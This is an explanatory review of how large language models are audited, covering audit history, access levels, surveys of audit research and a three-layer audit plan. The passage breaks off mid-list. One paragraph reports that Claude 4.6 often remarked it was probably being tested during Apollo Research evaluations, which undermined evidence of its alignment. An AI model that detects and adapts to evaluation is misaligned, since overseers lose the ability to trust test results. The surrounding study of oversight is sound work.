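# Auditing large language models: what audits disclose and who answers for the findings

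## What it means to audit a language model

An audit of a large language model is a structured check of the model, or of the company that provides it, against stated criteria, with reported findings. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow requests. The companies that build the most capable models keep much of the information about them private, including training data, internal test results and how their safeguards work. Customers, regulators and the people whom the models affect mostly have to rely on what the company tells them, and an audit is supposed to give them better evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the field "developing but still immature", and people in it use the word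 "audit" for quite different activities, partly for historical reasons.

### From housing tests to internet platforms

In accounting, an auditor compares a firm's books with a set of rules and signs an opinion. England first required such audits in the mid-19th century, to protect shareholders from company directors. In the social sciences, an audit is an experiment. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these experiments to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of racial discrimination. No civil rights statute yet covered what they found, so they could use the evidence only to persuade. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large in-person tests, in which people posed as prospective tenants and buyers. The tests showed discrimination against Black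 applicants across the country and influenced federal policy.

Researchers later began sending résumés instead of human testers, who always differ in more than race, because they could make two résumés identical except for the name. In the best-known such study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But résumé tests measure only one step of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues note that of more than 100 such employment studies covered by one review, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

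*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to internet platforms. Its opening case was SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Airline staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the airline adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights, often when they were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to give its own flights this preference. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

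Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for Google or YouTube. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what the code did, since a ranking depends on the data as much as on the program. They described five designs for an audit:

- reading the code;
- asking ordinary users what a platform showed them;
- collecting results with a script;
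- running fake accounts, or "sock puppets";
- recruiting real people to carry out set tasks.

They thought recruiting people the most promising, largely for legal reasons. A US computer-crime statute seemed to threaten researchers who used scripts and fake accounts, but not a person whom they paid to run searches. (In *Sandvig v. Barr* a federal judge later ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under that statute.)

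The experiment's purpose changed when it moved online. A housing test estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while a platform audit examines one company, which is likely to resist. Sandvig and colleagues compared the platform audit to investigative reporting. With chatbots the experiment became simple. The auditor swaps one name for another in a typed request and compares the replies. By 2021, Vecchione and colleagues wrote, people were using the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole companies, including their governance records, staff interviews and information security, which is closer to the word's earlier meaning in accounting.

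### One chatbot, several kinds of check

A software company might use another firm's language model to build a chatbot that drafts job references, then sell the chatbot to employers. A manager would type in a few facts about a departing employee and get back a letter.

An *evaluation* is any test of what the model does or can do. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule. For example, testers might submit five hundred employee records, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and score the letters for praise of ability. In *red-teaming*, testers act as adversaries and try to make the chatbot invent a theft or leak another employee's file. Testers can also study the people who use the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes trials that randomly assign people to work with or without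 an AI system. Here, such a trial would show whether managers write fairer letters with the chatbot than without it.

An *impact assessment* is a review, usually done before launch, of whom the tool could harm and what its owner will do about it. Canada requires federal institutions to complete one before they put an automated decision system into production. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the Canadian assessment as a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

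An audit can draw on all of these. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the audit as the formal process an organisation carries out systematically, and the evaluation as a test inside it. The auditor of the reference chatbot sets a criterion ("equal records get equally strong letters"), collects evidence, compares the evidence with the criterion and reports the result. Brundage and colleagues add *verification*, which means confirming a specific claim, such as the vendor's statement that it tested letters in twenty languages. An audit can examine the provider's procedures (a governance audit), the model before release (a model audit) or the finished chatbot (an application audit). These are the three layers of a now standard audit plan.

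### Who checks, and how much they can see

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit, the developer audits itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor audits on the developer's behalf. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. A consulting firm that the developer hires is therefore a second party, even if its staff are independent-minded.

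Other writers define these terms differently, so the meaning of a company's advertised "third-party audit" depends on whose definition it uses. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a check by another team in the same organisation as second-party. Cen and Alur call a hired contractor an "external" auditor. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reserve "third-party audit" for work by ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically for the job, and observe that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. Brundage and colleagues apply "third-party" to independent assessors who work with a company's confidential information under negotiated terms, and whom the company may be paying, although the contract test would make them second parties.

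An auditor's access is separate from their independence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor of the reference chatbot submits records and reads the resulting letters. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. Those probabilities could reveal a lean towards "diligent" for women and "brilliant" for men, even in letters that use neither word.

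An auditor with white-box access can inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity on a given input, and can train it further. Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers related material such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Most outsiders have only black-box access, through a website or an API (the interface other software uses to query the model). Cen and Alur consider this the minimum an auditor needs, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since examined this disagreement in controlled experiments.

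### Why a credit score is easier to audit

A typical credit-scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a score. An auditor can change one fact, run the model again and see whether the score changes. Auditing these models is not trivial, because lenders retrain them and buy them from vendors, but a language model is harder to audit in nearly every way.

A reference letter has no single number in it, so an auditor comparing two letters needs a measure, perhaps a count of adjectives about ability, and has to defend the claim that it tracks what a hiring manager would conclude from the letter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* discusses this problem as construct validity and warns against narrow proxies that are easy to score. Managers can also describe an employee to the model in any words they like, and as Casper and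 colleagues point out, nobody can test such a range completely. Auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb and can miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger.

The same request can also produce different letters, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Suppose the reference-writer invents a disciplinary offence in one letter out of a hundred, independently each time. An auditor who draws 20 letters has an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no invented offence. The auditor would need about 300 letters to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

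Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit explicitly as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, for instance that the chatbot treats men and women alike, works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The threshold for overturning it determines how often the test will wrongly fail a system that complies. If the presumption is reversed, the company has to collect the evidence to show that its chatbot is fair.

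The model that drafts references also writes code and answers medical questions, so a good result on one use is weak evidence about the others. Developers also change models after release, sometimes without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Outsiders cannot keep a copy of a closed model, so repeating a test depends on logs and saved prompts, and on the developer still offering the old version.

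Several firms also stand between the model and the person the letter describes. One company trains the model, another adds hidden instructions and filters and sells the chatbot, and the employer decides whether anyone reads the letter before it goes out. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. The auditor may therefore be unable to tell which company caused a bad letter. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that builds on another's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

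A language model may detect that it is being tested, a problem with no counterpart in credit scoring. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably under test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

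### Two gaps, and the risk of false assurance

Even a technically sound audit can fail the public. A *transparency gap* exists when outsiders cannot get the information they need to check a system or its audit. An *accountability gap* exists when nobody has to answer for a finding or act on it. Two cases discussed in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, German Marshall Fund, 2022) show that either gap can exist without the other.

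Laura Murphy, who had earlier been an official at the American Civil Liberties Union, led an audit of Facebook's effect on civil rights that the company (now Meta) ordered in 2018. In the final report, published in July 2020, the auditors wrote that the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump represented "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook was not obliged to respond. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them.

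A bill proposed in Washington, DC, in 2021 had the reverse problem. Businesses would have to audit their own algorithms for discrimination every year, carry out a plan to reduce the risks they found, and report to the city's attorney general. They would have to answer for the findings, but the public would not see the reports, at least at first.

Goodman and Trehu's larger worry is what they call audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it should have exposed, because the company can point to a clean report. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google submitted a privacy assessment to the US Federal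 Trade Commission that suggested perfect compliance, for a period in which it had lost several court rulings over its services. Assessments of that type measure a firm against its own goals, so a firm can do well on one while breaking the law.

These are individual cases, all from 2022 or earlier, and none involves a language model. They show that false assurance happens, but not how often. The Facebook audit is also an imperfect example, since its auditors were independent enough to publish a damning report, and Murphy later wrote that it had produced important results that the company's later crisis overshadowed.

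The German Marshall Fund paper's remedy is for auditors to state in every audit who conducted it, what it covered, why, and by what standard. The Netherlands Court of Audit came close in 2022, when it applied a published framework to nine government algorithms and found that only three met the requirements. Reports on language models mostly fall well short of this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, from developers and outside testers, giving each item between 0 (absent) and 2 (thorough). The average score was 1.25 for descriptions of what the testers had examined, 0.35 for information about the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 for information about how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Some of the testing may have been excellent, but a reader would have had trouble telling which.

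## What reviews of algorithm-audit research have found

Staufer and colleagues judged individual reports, while other researchers have surveyed the whole field by counting published audits, questioning auditors and cataloguing their tools. Most of the audits they found examined search engines, social media feeds, hiring software or government risk scores rather than language models. The reviewers defined "audit" differently, so their totals are not comparable.

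### Platforms, places and languages

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, looked at where audit research happens and in which languages. (WEIRD is a psychology acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.) They screened 3,590 papers from an academic database, published up to the end of 2024, and kept 176 peer-reviewed studies that tested a platform for problematic behaviour. They included only platforms the public can use directly, such as search engines and online shops. A researcher in Lagos can query Google about as easily as one in Boston, so unequal access to the platforms would not explain a skew in the research.

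The studies are heavily skewed toward a few platforms, countries and languages. Google Search featured in 67 of them and YouTube in 31, while only two covered Instagram. A hundred studies used data from the United States. Germany came next with 24, and another 44 mixed countries in ways the reviewers could not separate. English featured in 132 of the 175 studies for which language mattered, German in 15, and Spanish and Mandarin Chinese in five each. No study focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers.

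English accounts for 75 percent of audits, compared with about 49 percent of online content, and English speakers make up about 18 percent of the world's population. English is therefore less overrepresented relative to the web than to the world's population. Spanish and Japanese are underrepresented by both measures.

An audit's findings in one country may not hold in another, even when a platform runs the same code in both, because the code selects from different material. A social media feed that favours right-leaning posts in the US may not do so in a country with six parties, or in one where the government controls the press. Urman and colleagues also found that 32 of the 38 studies that examined gender treated it as binary, and that 11 of the 17 that examined race looked only at the US.

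The researchers' locations partly explain this. More than half the papers had an author at an American institution. But researchers based in Switzerland contributed to 15 audits, and none of the 176 studies focused on Switzerland.

The reviewers also searched in five other European languages and Mandarin and found no empirical audits, so the skew in academic work is probably not just a result of searching in English. It may not hold for work that regulators, journalists and campaigners do outside the academic press.

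### Which audits changed something

For *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022. They also looked outside universities, reading the reports and websites of selected law firms, consultancies, newsrooms, civil society groups and government agencies. For each kind of auditor they recorded motives, methods and documented consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a change to the product. They call an auditor "internal" if it has any contract with the audited company, so the term covers both first- and second-party audits.

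The academic papers mostly reported measurements. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in about a third of the abstracts on products, models and algorithms, and "accountability" in 14 percent. Few papers demanded changes, but some led to them. *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial facial-analysis software, led to better products, and an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used image dataset, led to the dataset's withdrawal.

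Auditors outside universities had more to show:

- Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped overturn the algorithm that graded British A-level exams, and halt one that the Home Office used to sort visa applications.
- The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities.
- Work by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup prompted regulatory action and helped end an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients.
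- The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which can impose penalties, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

The effects of commercial audits were much harder to find. The law firm Luminos.Law markets its work as "privileged and confidential". It did publish an audit of RoBERTa, an open-source language model, but Birhane and colleagues could not identify any effect on practice. HireVue, a hiring-software company, had commissioned its own audit and set the scope. It stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

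Birhane and colleagues attribute an audit's effectiveness mainly to what auditors do before and after testing. Effective auditors chose a named target, made a specific demand and took the results to people who could act on them. The researchers thought this mattered more than whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after launch. Internal auditors can see more and start sooner, but managers may still ignore them.

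The comparison between groups is uneven because the reviewers picked prominent newsrooms and campaign groups and compared them with hundreds of ordinary conference papers, many of which might take years to have an effect. Their examples show that audits can force change and some of the ways this happens, but not how often audits by journalists or academics succeed. Researchers have since directly tracked what companies did with outside evaluators' findings about language models.

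### What auditors say they lack

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, interviewed leading practitioners and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit. The rest included researchers, advocates and a few regulators.

The most common complaint was that nobody had to act on the results. Of 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 could not require changes before launch. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the organisation never made.

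Auditors ranked cost and getting a company to agree to an audit as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed companies' reluctance on fear of liability. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the audit firm Parity, said that some corporate legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

Most auditors (82 percent) agreed in principle that they should publish at least some documentation. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Many cited client confidentiality. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said clients would not hire her if she insisted on disclosure.

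Auditors with more access tended to have less freedom to publish. No first-party auditor reported lacking data or technical access, compared with 58 percent of second-party and half of third-party auditors. But first- and second-party auditors reported restrictions on disclosure that third-party auditors generally did not. The groups were very small (12, 16 and 11 people), so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

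Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations to lawmakers and the industry:

- Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
- Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them.
- Require disclosure of key findings for peer review.
- Take account of real-world harm, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
- Involve the people whom the system is most likely to harm.
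- Evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

Respondents widely supported the first four but disagreed on the details. Although 95 percent wanted mandatory audits, about half wanted them only for high-stakes systems, and 42 percent wanted them for all. Respondents also split almost evenly over whether companies should publish full results or only key metrics. Accreditation was among the three lowest-ranked of 13 regulatory options, and the researchers cautioned that it should not shut out journalists and community groups. Forty-one percent of auditors called it critical to involve people at risk of harm, but only two people supplied documentation showing that they had done so.

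The survey mostly covers American practice in its early years. Ninety responses came from the US, and one each came from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America.

### Where auditors have few tools

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting checklists and guidebooks as well as software. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit each one supports. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. The paper gives two slightly different sets of counts, and the figures here are the lower ones.

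| Stage of the audit | What the tools do | Tools |
|---|---|---:|
| Discovering harms | Find systems worth auditing and collect reports of harm | 43 |
| Setting standards | State principles, supply checklists and document systems | 184 |
| Getting access from the owner | Provide APIs or secure ways to share data | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | Scrape sites, run bots or gather data that users donate | 42 |
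| Analysing performance | Measure accuracy and fairness, or explain outputs | 116 |
| Communicating findings | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to harms | 13 |

Tools are scarce at the beginning and end of the audit process and at the point where an auditor needs something from the company. Counting tools can mislead, since an auditor may need only one good scraper, and holding a press conference requires no software. The large number of tools for standards is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists, and only 8 percent of the tools for that stage contained code or data.

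The interviews support the finding better than the counts do. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own, and access to data was one of their most common complaints. Reddit and Twitter had begun charging high prices for APIs that auditors had relied on. Companies often wanted to know what an auditor planned to test before granting access, which gave them a chance to prepare. For-profit companies had built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access and decided what those tools would show. One interviewee wanted the law to require an "inspectability API" that would let researchers test a platform with different user profiles and locations.

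Despite the 184 tools for setting standards, auditors struggled to find standards they could use. Some found the available frameworks too vague to apply to a particular system, and others found them too narrow because they covered little besides fairness. One auditor at a civil society group worried that lawmakers were writing audits into policy without answering the basic question "What are we auditing for?"

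Ojewale and colleagues searched mainly in English and recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts. Their collection would not include private tools that companies never advertise, so the counts may understate how well equipped company staff are.

### From search engines to chatbots

Little of this research covers language models. The academic sample of Birhane and colleagues ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Urman and colleagues found 13 audits of generative AI, all since 2023, and seven studies that tested ChatGPT. They suspect they missed many more, because people who test language models tend to call the work "evaluation" instead of using auditing terms.

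Of the reviews' findings, those about power carry over best to large language models. An auditor who cannot make a company fix its hiring software cannot make it fix a chatbot either, unless a contract or law gives the auditor that power. Confidentiality agreements work the same way in audits of both. The uneven coverage of languages may matter more for chatbots, because their product is language, but none of these four reviews measured whether it does.

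Test methods are the hardest part of earlier audits to reuse. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reviews existing methods of testing language models for dialect bias and concludes that auditors cannot apply them to chatbots unchanged. A test may not measure the harm that matters (a problem of substantive validity) or may not resemble ordinary use (ecological validity). The paper instead proposes measuring whether a chatbot gives worse service to people who write in a particular dialect.

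The choice of prompts limits what an audit can show. A program called Multi-VALUE can rewrite a prompt in African American or Singaporean English. If a chatbot answers the rewritten prompt badly, the auditor has evidence of bias against that kind of text, but not yet of bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans, who might phrase the request differently. Prompts written by people give stronger evidence. The framework leaves open whether outside auditors, who usually have less money than companies, are more justified in using generated prompts.

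Chatbots also personalise their replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which answers to the same prompt differed between direct calls to a model and real users' sessions.

### Reviews from 2026

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits that look beyond the model to the software and people around it. For a chatbot that drafts job references, such an audit might check whether employee records reach the model intact and whether a manager corrects the letter. They started with 4,259 documents, most of them from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58.

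The reviewers compared these audits with practice in aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow an established standard and test the whole system. All 58 audits tested the whole system, because the reviewers had selected only those that did. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify an auditor's role. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method rather than applying an existing one, so the weak results partly reflect a young literature and not only poor practice.

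Fewer than 30 percent of the 58 covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Those that did usually examined the model's risks separately from the risks of using it, and model suppliers rarely worked with the companies building on their models to trace problems from one to the other. Companies that depend on a supplier can also lose access to the model. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm could seek recourse only through a Google Form.

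Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, focused on language models and who answers for them. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to March 2026, found 4,512 records and included 122 studies, along with 12 regulatory and standards documents. They treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum to which the actor must answer for what happened. On this view, accountability requires more than publishing information or explaining how a model reached an answer.

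They report four persistent gaps:

- Writers call for human oversight without stating which person reviews an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.
- Researchers have no shared measures of accountability. They measure invented facts and bias, but not oversight or redress.
- Technical researchers and governance researchers work largely apart.
- Most proposed mechanisms rest on argument, with little testing.

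One of Chaturvedi and colleagues' worked examples shows how a technical setting can hide a decision about responsibility. A hospital's software checks a chatbot's answer against a set of medical guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. The software sends the answer to a person for review if the hospital has set the threshold at 0.85, but would let it through at 0.70. Somebody has to choose the threshold by weighing missed errors against false alarms, and the researchers want the organisation to record the reasons.

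Their proposed remedy, the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, divides responsibility among four layers: the origins of the model and data, the application's logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Its creators describe it as a synthesis of the literature and have not validated it, so the fourth gap also applies to the framework.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed academic evaluations rather than audits, but auditors and regulators may rely on the same literature. From 112,303 candidate records dated January 2022 to April 2026, it identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. It then compared the tested models with the most capable model publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score that is 150 for GPT-5.

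The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best one grew by about four points a year. Some researchers used an old model, and others used a cheaper version of a current one.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full text gave the date of the test, so the researchers had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. That smaller figure may not apply to the rest, because papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways.

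Missing settings more directly hinder anyone who wants to check a result. Many newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often turn this reasoning on or off. Of the full-text papers that tested such models, 21.2 percent stated which setting they had used. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper might test a small, cheap model without web search or reasoning and report that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor who read only the abstract would have no way to know that the test was so limited.

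Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they warn that findings from older models may still hold, since a newer model might fail in the same way. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist for journals to enforce, and they want research funders to help pay for access to current models.

### The gaps and the evidence for them

| Review | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Urman and colleagues | Audits concentrate on a few platforms, the US and English | 176 studies: 67 on Google Search, 100 with US data, 132 with English |
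| Birhane and colleagues | Many audits measure problems without leading to accountability | 341 academic studies and selected cases from other fields; no comparable success rates |
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Companies need not act on findings, and auditors rarely publish | 28 of 43 auditors had no commitment to fix problems; 4 of 43 linked to results |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Auditors have few tools for access, communication or advocacy | 390 tools: 12 for access, 2 for communication, 13 for advocacy; 35 interviewees |
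| Davis and colleagues | Audits of whole systems lack independence and common standards | 58 audits: nearly 75 percent internal, under 5 percent citing an established standard |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Oversight is vague, and accountability has no shared measures | 122 studies and 12 regulatory or standards documents |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Evaluations trail the newest models and omit test settings | Median gap of 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, or 3.52 where papers gave dates; 21.2 percent of full-text papers on reasoning models stated the reasoning setting |

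## A three-part plan for auditing providers, models and applications

Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that the available standards were either too vague or too narrow. Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi had already proposed a procedure for language models in 2023. It combines governance, model and application audits, all done by independent auditors. A lot of later work adapts or challenges this procedure.

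Each kind of audit has an older counterpart. IT auditors review how a company develops software and controls quality, computer scientists test whether programs behave as specified, and certification bodies test consumer goods before they go on sale. The four researchers' main contribution was to connect these practices, so that auditors at each layer use the results from the other two.

### Why check both procedures and performance

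*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) divides earlier research into work on process-oriented audits, which examine a company's management and quality control, and work on technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does with different inputs. Researchers in the two strands seldom engage with each other's work.

The argument for combining the two is that neither is enough alone. An auditor of procedures can confirm that a company assesses risks, keeps records and gives someone the authority to stop a release. But nobody can foresee everything a system will do once people use it, so a well-run company may still release a faulty model. An auditor of performance can find some of those faults, but a good test result does not show that the company would notice the next fault. Mökander points to safety engineering, where most accidents come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather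 than broken components.

Language models complicate performance audits because they have many uses and their developers have limited knowledge of how other firms will use them. The plan therefore splits the performance audit in two. Model auditors measure properties that carry over to many uses, while application auditors judge one product in its setting, under the laws and professional standards that apply there.

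The researchers argue that auditors should look beyond applications, even if that is where people come to harm. They call the choice between auditing applications and auditing the technology behind them a false dichotomy. Firms that build on a model usually cannot see how its developer collected the training data, and the developer is better placed to fix problems with that data.

The researchers also want the audits to be external and collaborative. Internal auditors may collude with managers, but outsiders need the company's information and expertise. To show that better risk management can fix a model, the researchers cite the companies that improved their facial-analysis software after *Gender Shades*. That example fits poorly with the call for collaboration, because outsiders carried out the audit without the companies' help.

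### What happens at each layer

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | The provider's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | The model's capabilities and limits, and its training data | A product's purpose and its effects on people |
| When | During development and before release | After initial training, before release | Before launch and continuously afterwards |
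| Who | Independent auditors who know corporate governance | Independent auditors who know machine learning | Independent auditors who know the field of use |
| Criteria | Good practice in software development and risk management; legal duties | Benchmarks and other tests of chosen properties | Laws, sector standards, ethics principles and the provider's permitted uses |
| Resulting document | A full report for managers and directors, with extracts for authorities and application developers | A report on the model's limits, which feeds its public documentation | Published results, at least in summary, and logs of the product's outputs |

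Governance auditors check whether the provider's management can catch risks specific to language models, record how the provider developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to premises, documents and staff. The researchers call this kind of audit "white-box auditing", although the term more often refers to audits with access to a model's weights and internal activity.

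The record, or audit trail, covers the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Ojewale and Suresh have since written open-source software for keeping one, described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The software adds each event to a tamper-evident log and links technical changes to approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it.

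The governance report has less force than its place in the plan suggests, because companies usually keep such reports private and, under the plan, providers decide whether to follow the recommendations. A provider could undergo a thorough governance audit, keep most of the findings to itself and change nothing, so this layer leaves room for gaps in both transparency and accountability.

Model auditors choose properties that matter ethically, carry over to later products and lend themselves to measurement. The researchers give four examples:

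- **Performance** is how well the model does on a wide range of tasks, often compared with people.
- **Robustness** is how well it copes with unusual or hostile inputs.
- **Information security**, in the narrow sense they use here, is how hard it is to extract training data from the model.
- **Truthfulness** is how far the model avoids falsehoods. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas and produces a percentage score. A high score is weak evidence about a specialised subject such as employment law.

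Exposure is one measure of information security. In a common version of the test, the developer hides a random six-digit number in the training data. After training, a tester ranks all one million possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. Exposure is log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank). If the hidden number ranks first, its exposure is about 20, which suggests that the model memorised it. A number halfway down the list has an exposure of 1. Because the developer must insert the number before training, this version requires the developer's cooperation well before the model audit begins.

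An application audit has two parts. In a functionality audit, auditors ask whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it falls within the uses that the model's provider intended. In an impact audit, they measure the product's effects on different groups and on the environment, regardless of its purpose. Auditors can do much of this with only black-box access. Under the plan, every provider would have to undergo governance and model audits, but application audits would be used more selectively.

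### A recruitment assistant with three faults

Suppose a provider trains a model, and a software firm uses it to build an assistant that reads job applications and suggests a shortlist. The provider, the model and the assistant each have a different fault.

The provider's rules require every model to pass a set of safety tests before release, but a product manager can waive a failed test without recording why. The current model happened to pass them all, and model auditors find no fault in it. Testing the assistant wouldn't reveal the problem either. Governance auditors discover it when they ask who can waive a failed test and find no record of past waivers.

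The model has memorised names and home addresses from CVs that people posted online, and certain prompts make it reproduce them. The provider followed a sensible procedure for removing personal data, but the procedure missed some files, so governance auditors see an orderly process. Application auditors submit ordinary job applications, which do not trigger the leak. Even if a strange address did appear, they would have no training data to check it against. Model auditors can try to extract personal data and compare the output with the training files.

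The software firm has instructed the assistant to favour "uninterrupted employment". Application auditors take 100 applications and copy each one, replacing a year of work with a year of parental leave. The assistant shortlists 40 of the originals and 22 of the copies. The auditors have evidence that the assistant penalises people who take parental leave, and can assess whether this breaks local employment law. Governance and model auditors would have missed this, because the software firm wrote the instruction after the provider released the model.

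Real faults would not always belong to just one type of audit. A governance auditor who checked a sample of training files might find the CVs, and the researchers accept that both governance and model auditors may need to examine training data.

Auditors also have to share findings between layers. If model auditors report that the model is less accurate on text by non-native English writers, application auditors know to test job applications from such writers and to ask what the software firm did about the weakness. If the provider's documentation prohibits automatic rejection of applicants, application auditors check whether employers can switch that feature on.

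After launch, the assistant's logs record what it recommends in practice, and the provider can use them to retrain the model and correct its documentation. At the next governance audit, auditors check whether anyone at the provider reads the logs and has the authority to act on them.

Under the plan, application auditors can catch a bad instruction, but no layer includes a full review of the software firm's procedures, such as who may change the instructions later. The researchers considered governance audits for firms that build applications, but thought them too difficult because so many firms build on the same models.

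### Limits the researchers concede

Many of the properties that auditors would check have no agreed measure. People who agree that a recruitment assistant should be fair may mean incompatible things by it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women have. An assistant that shortlists every licensed applicant and nobody else selects 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. To equalise the rates, it would have to pass over licensed men or shortlist unlicensed women. An auditor can measure whether applicants are treated the same by licence or whether men and women are selected at the same rate, but the researchers regard the choice between these kinds of fairness as political. They also warn that a measure becomes less useful once companies start aiming for it.

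The plan also lacks institutions to carry it out. The researchers describe five possible arrangements, each with a precedent:

- a private firm that the provider chooses and pays, as in financial accounting;
- a government agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration;
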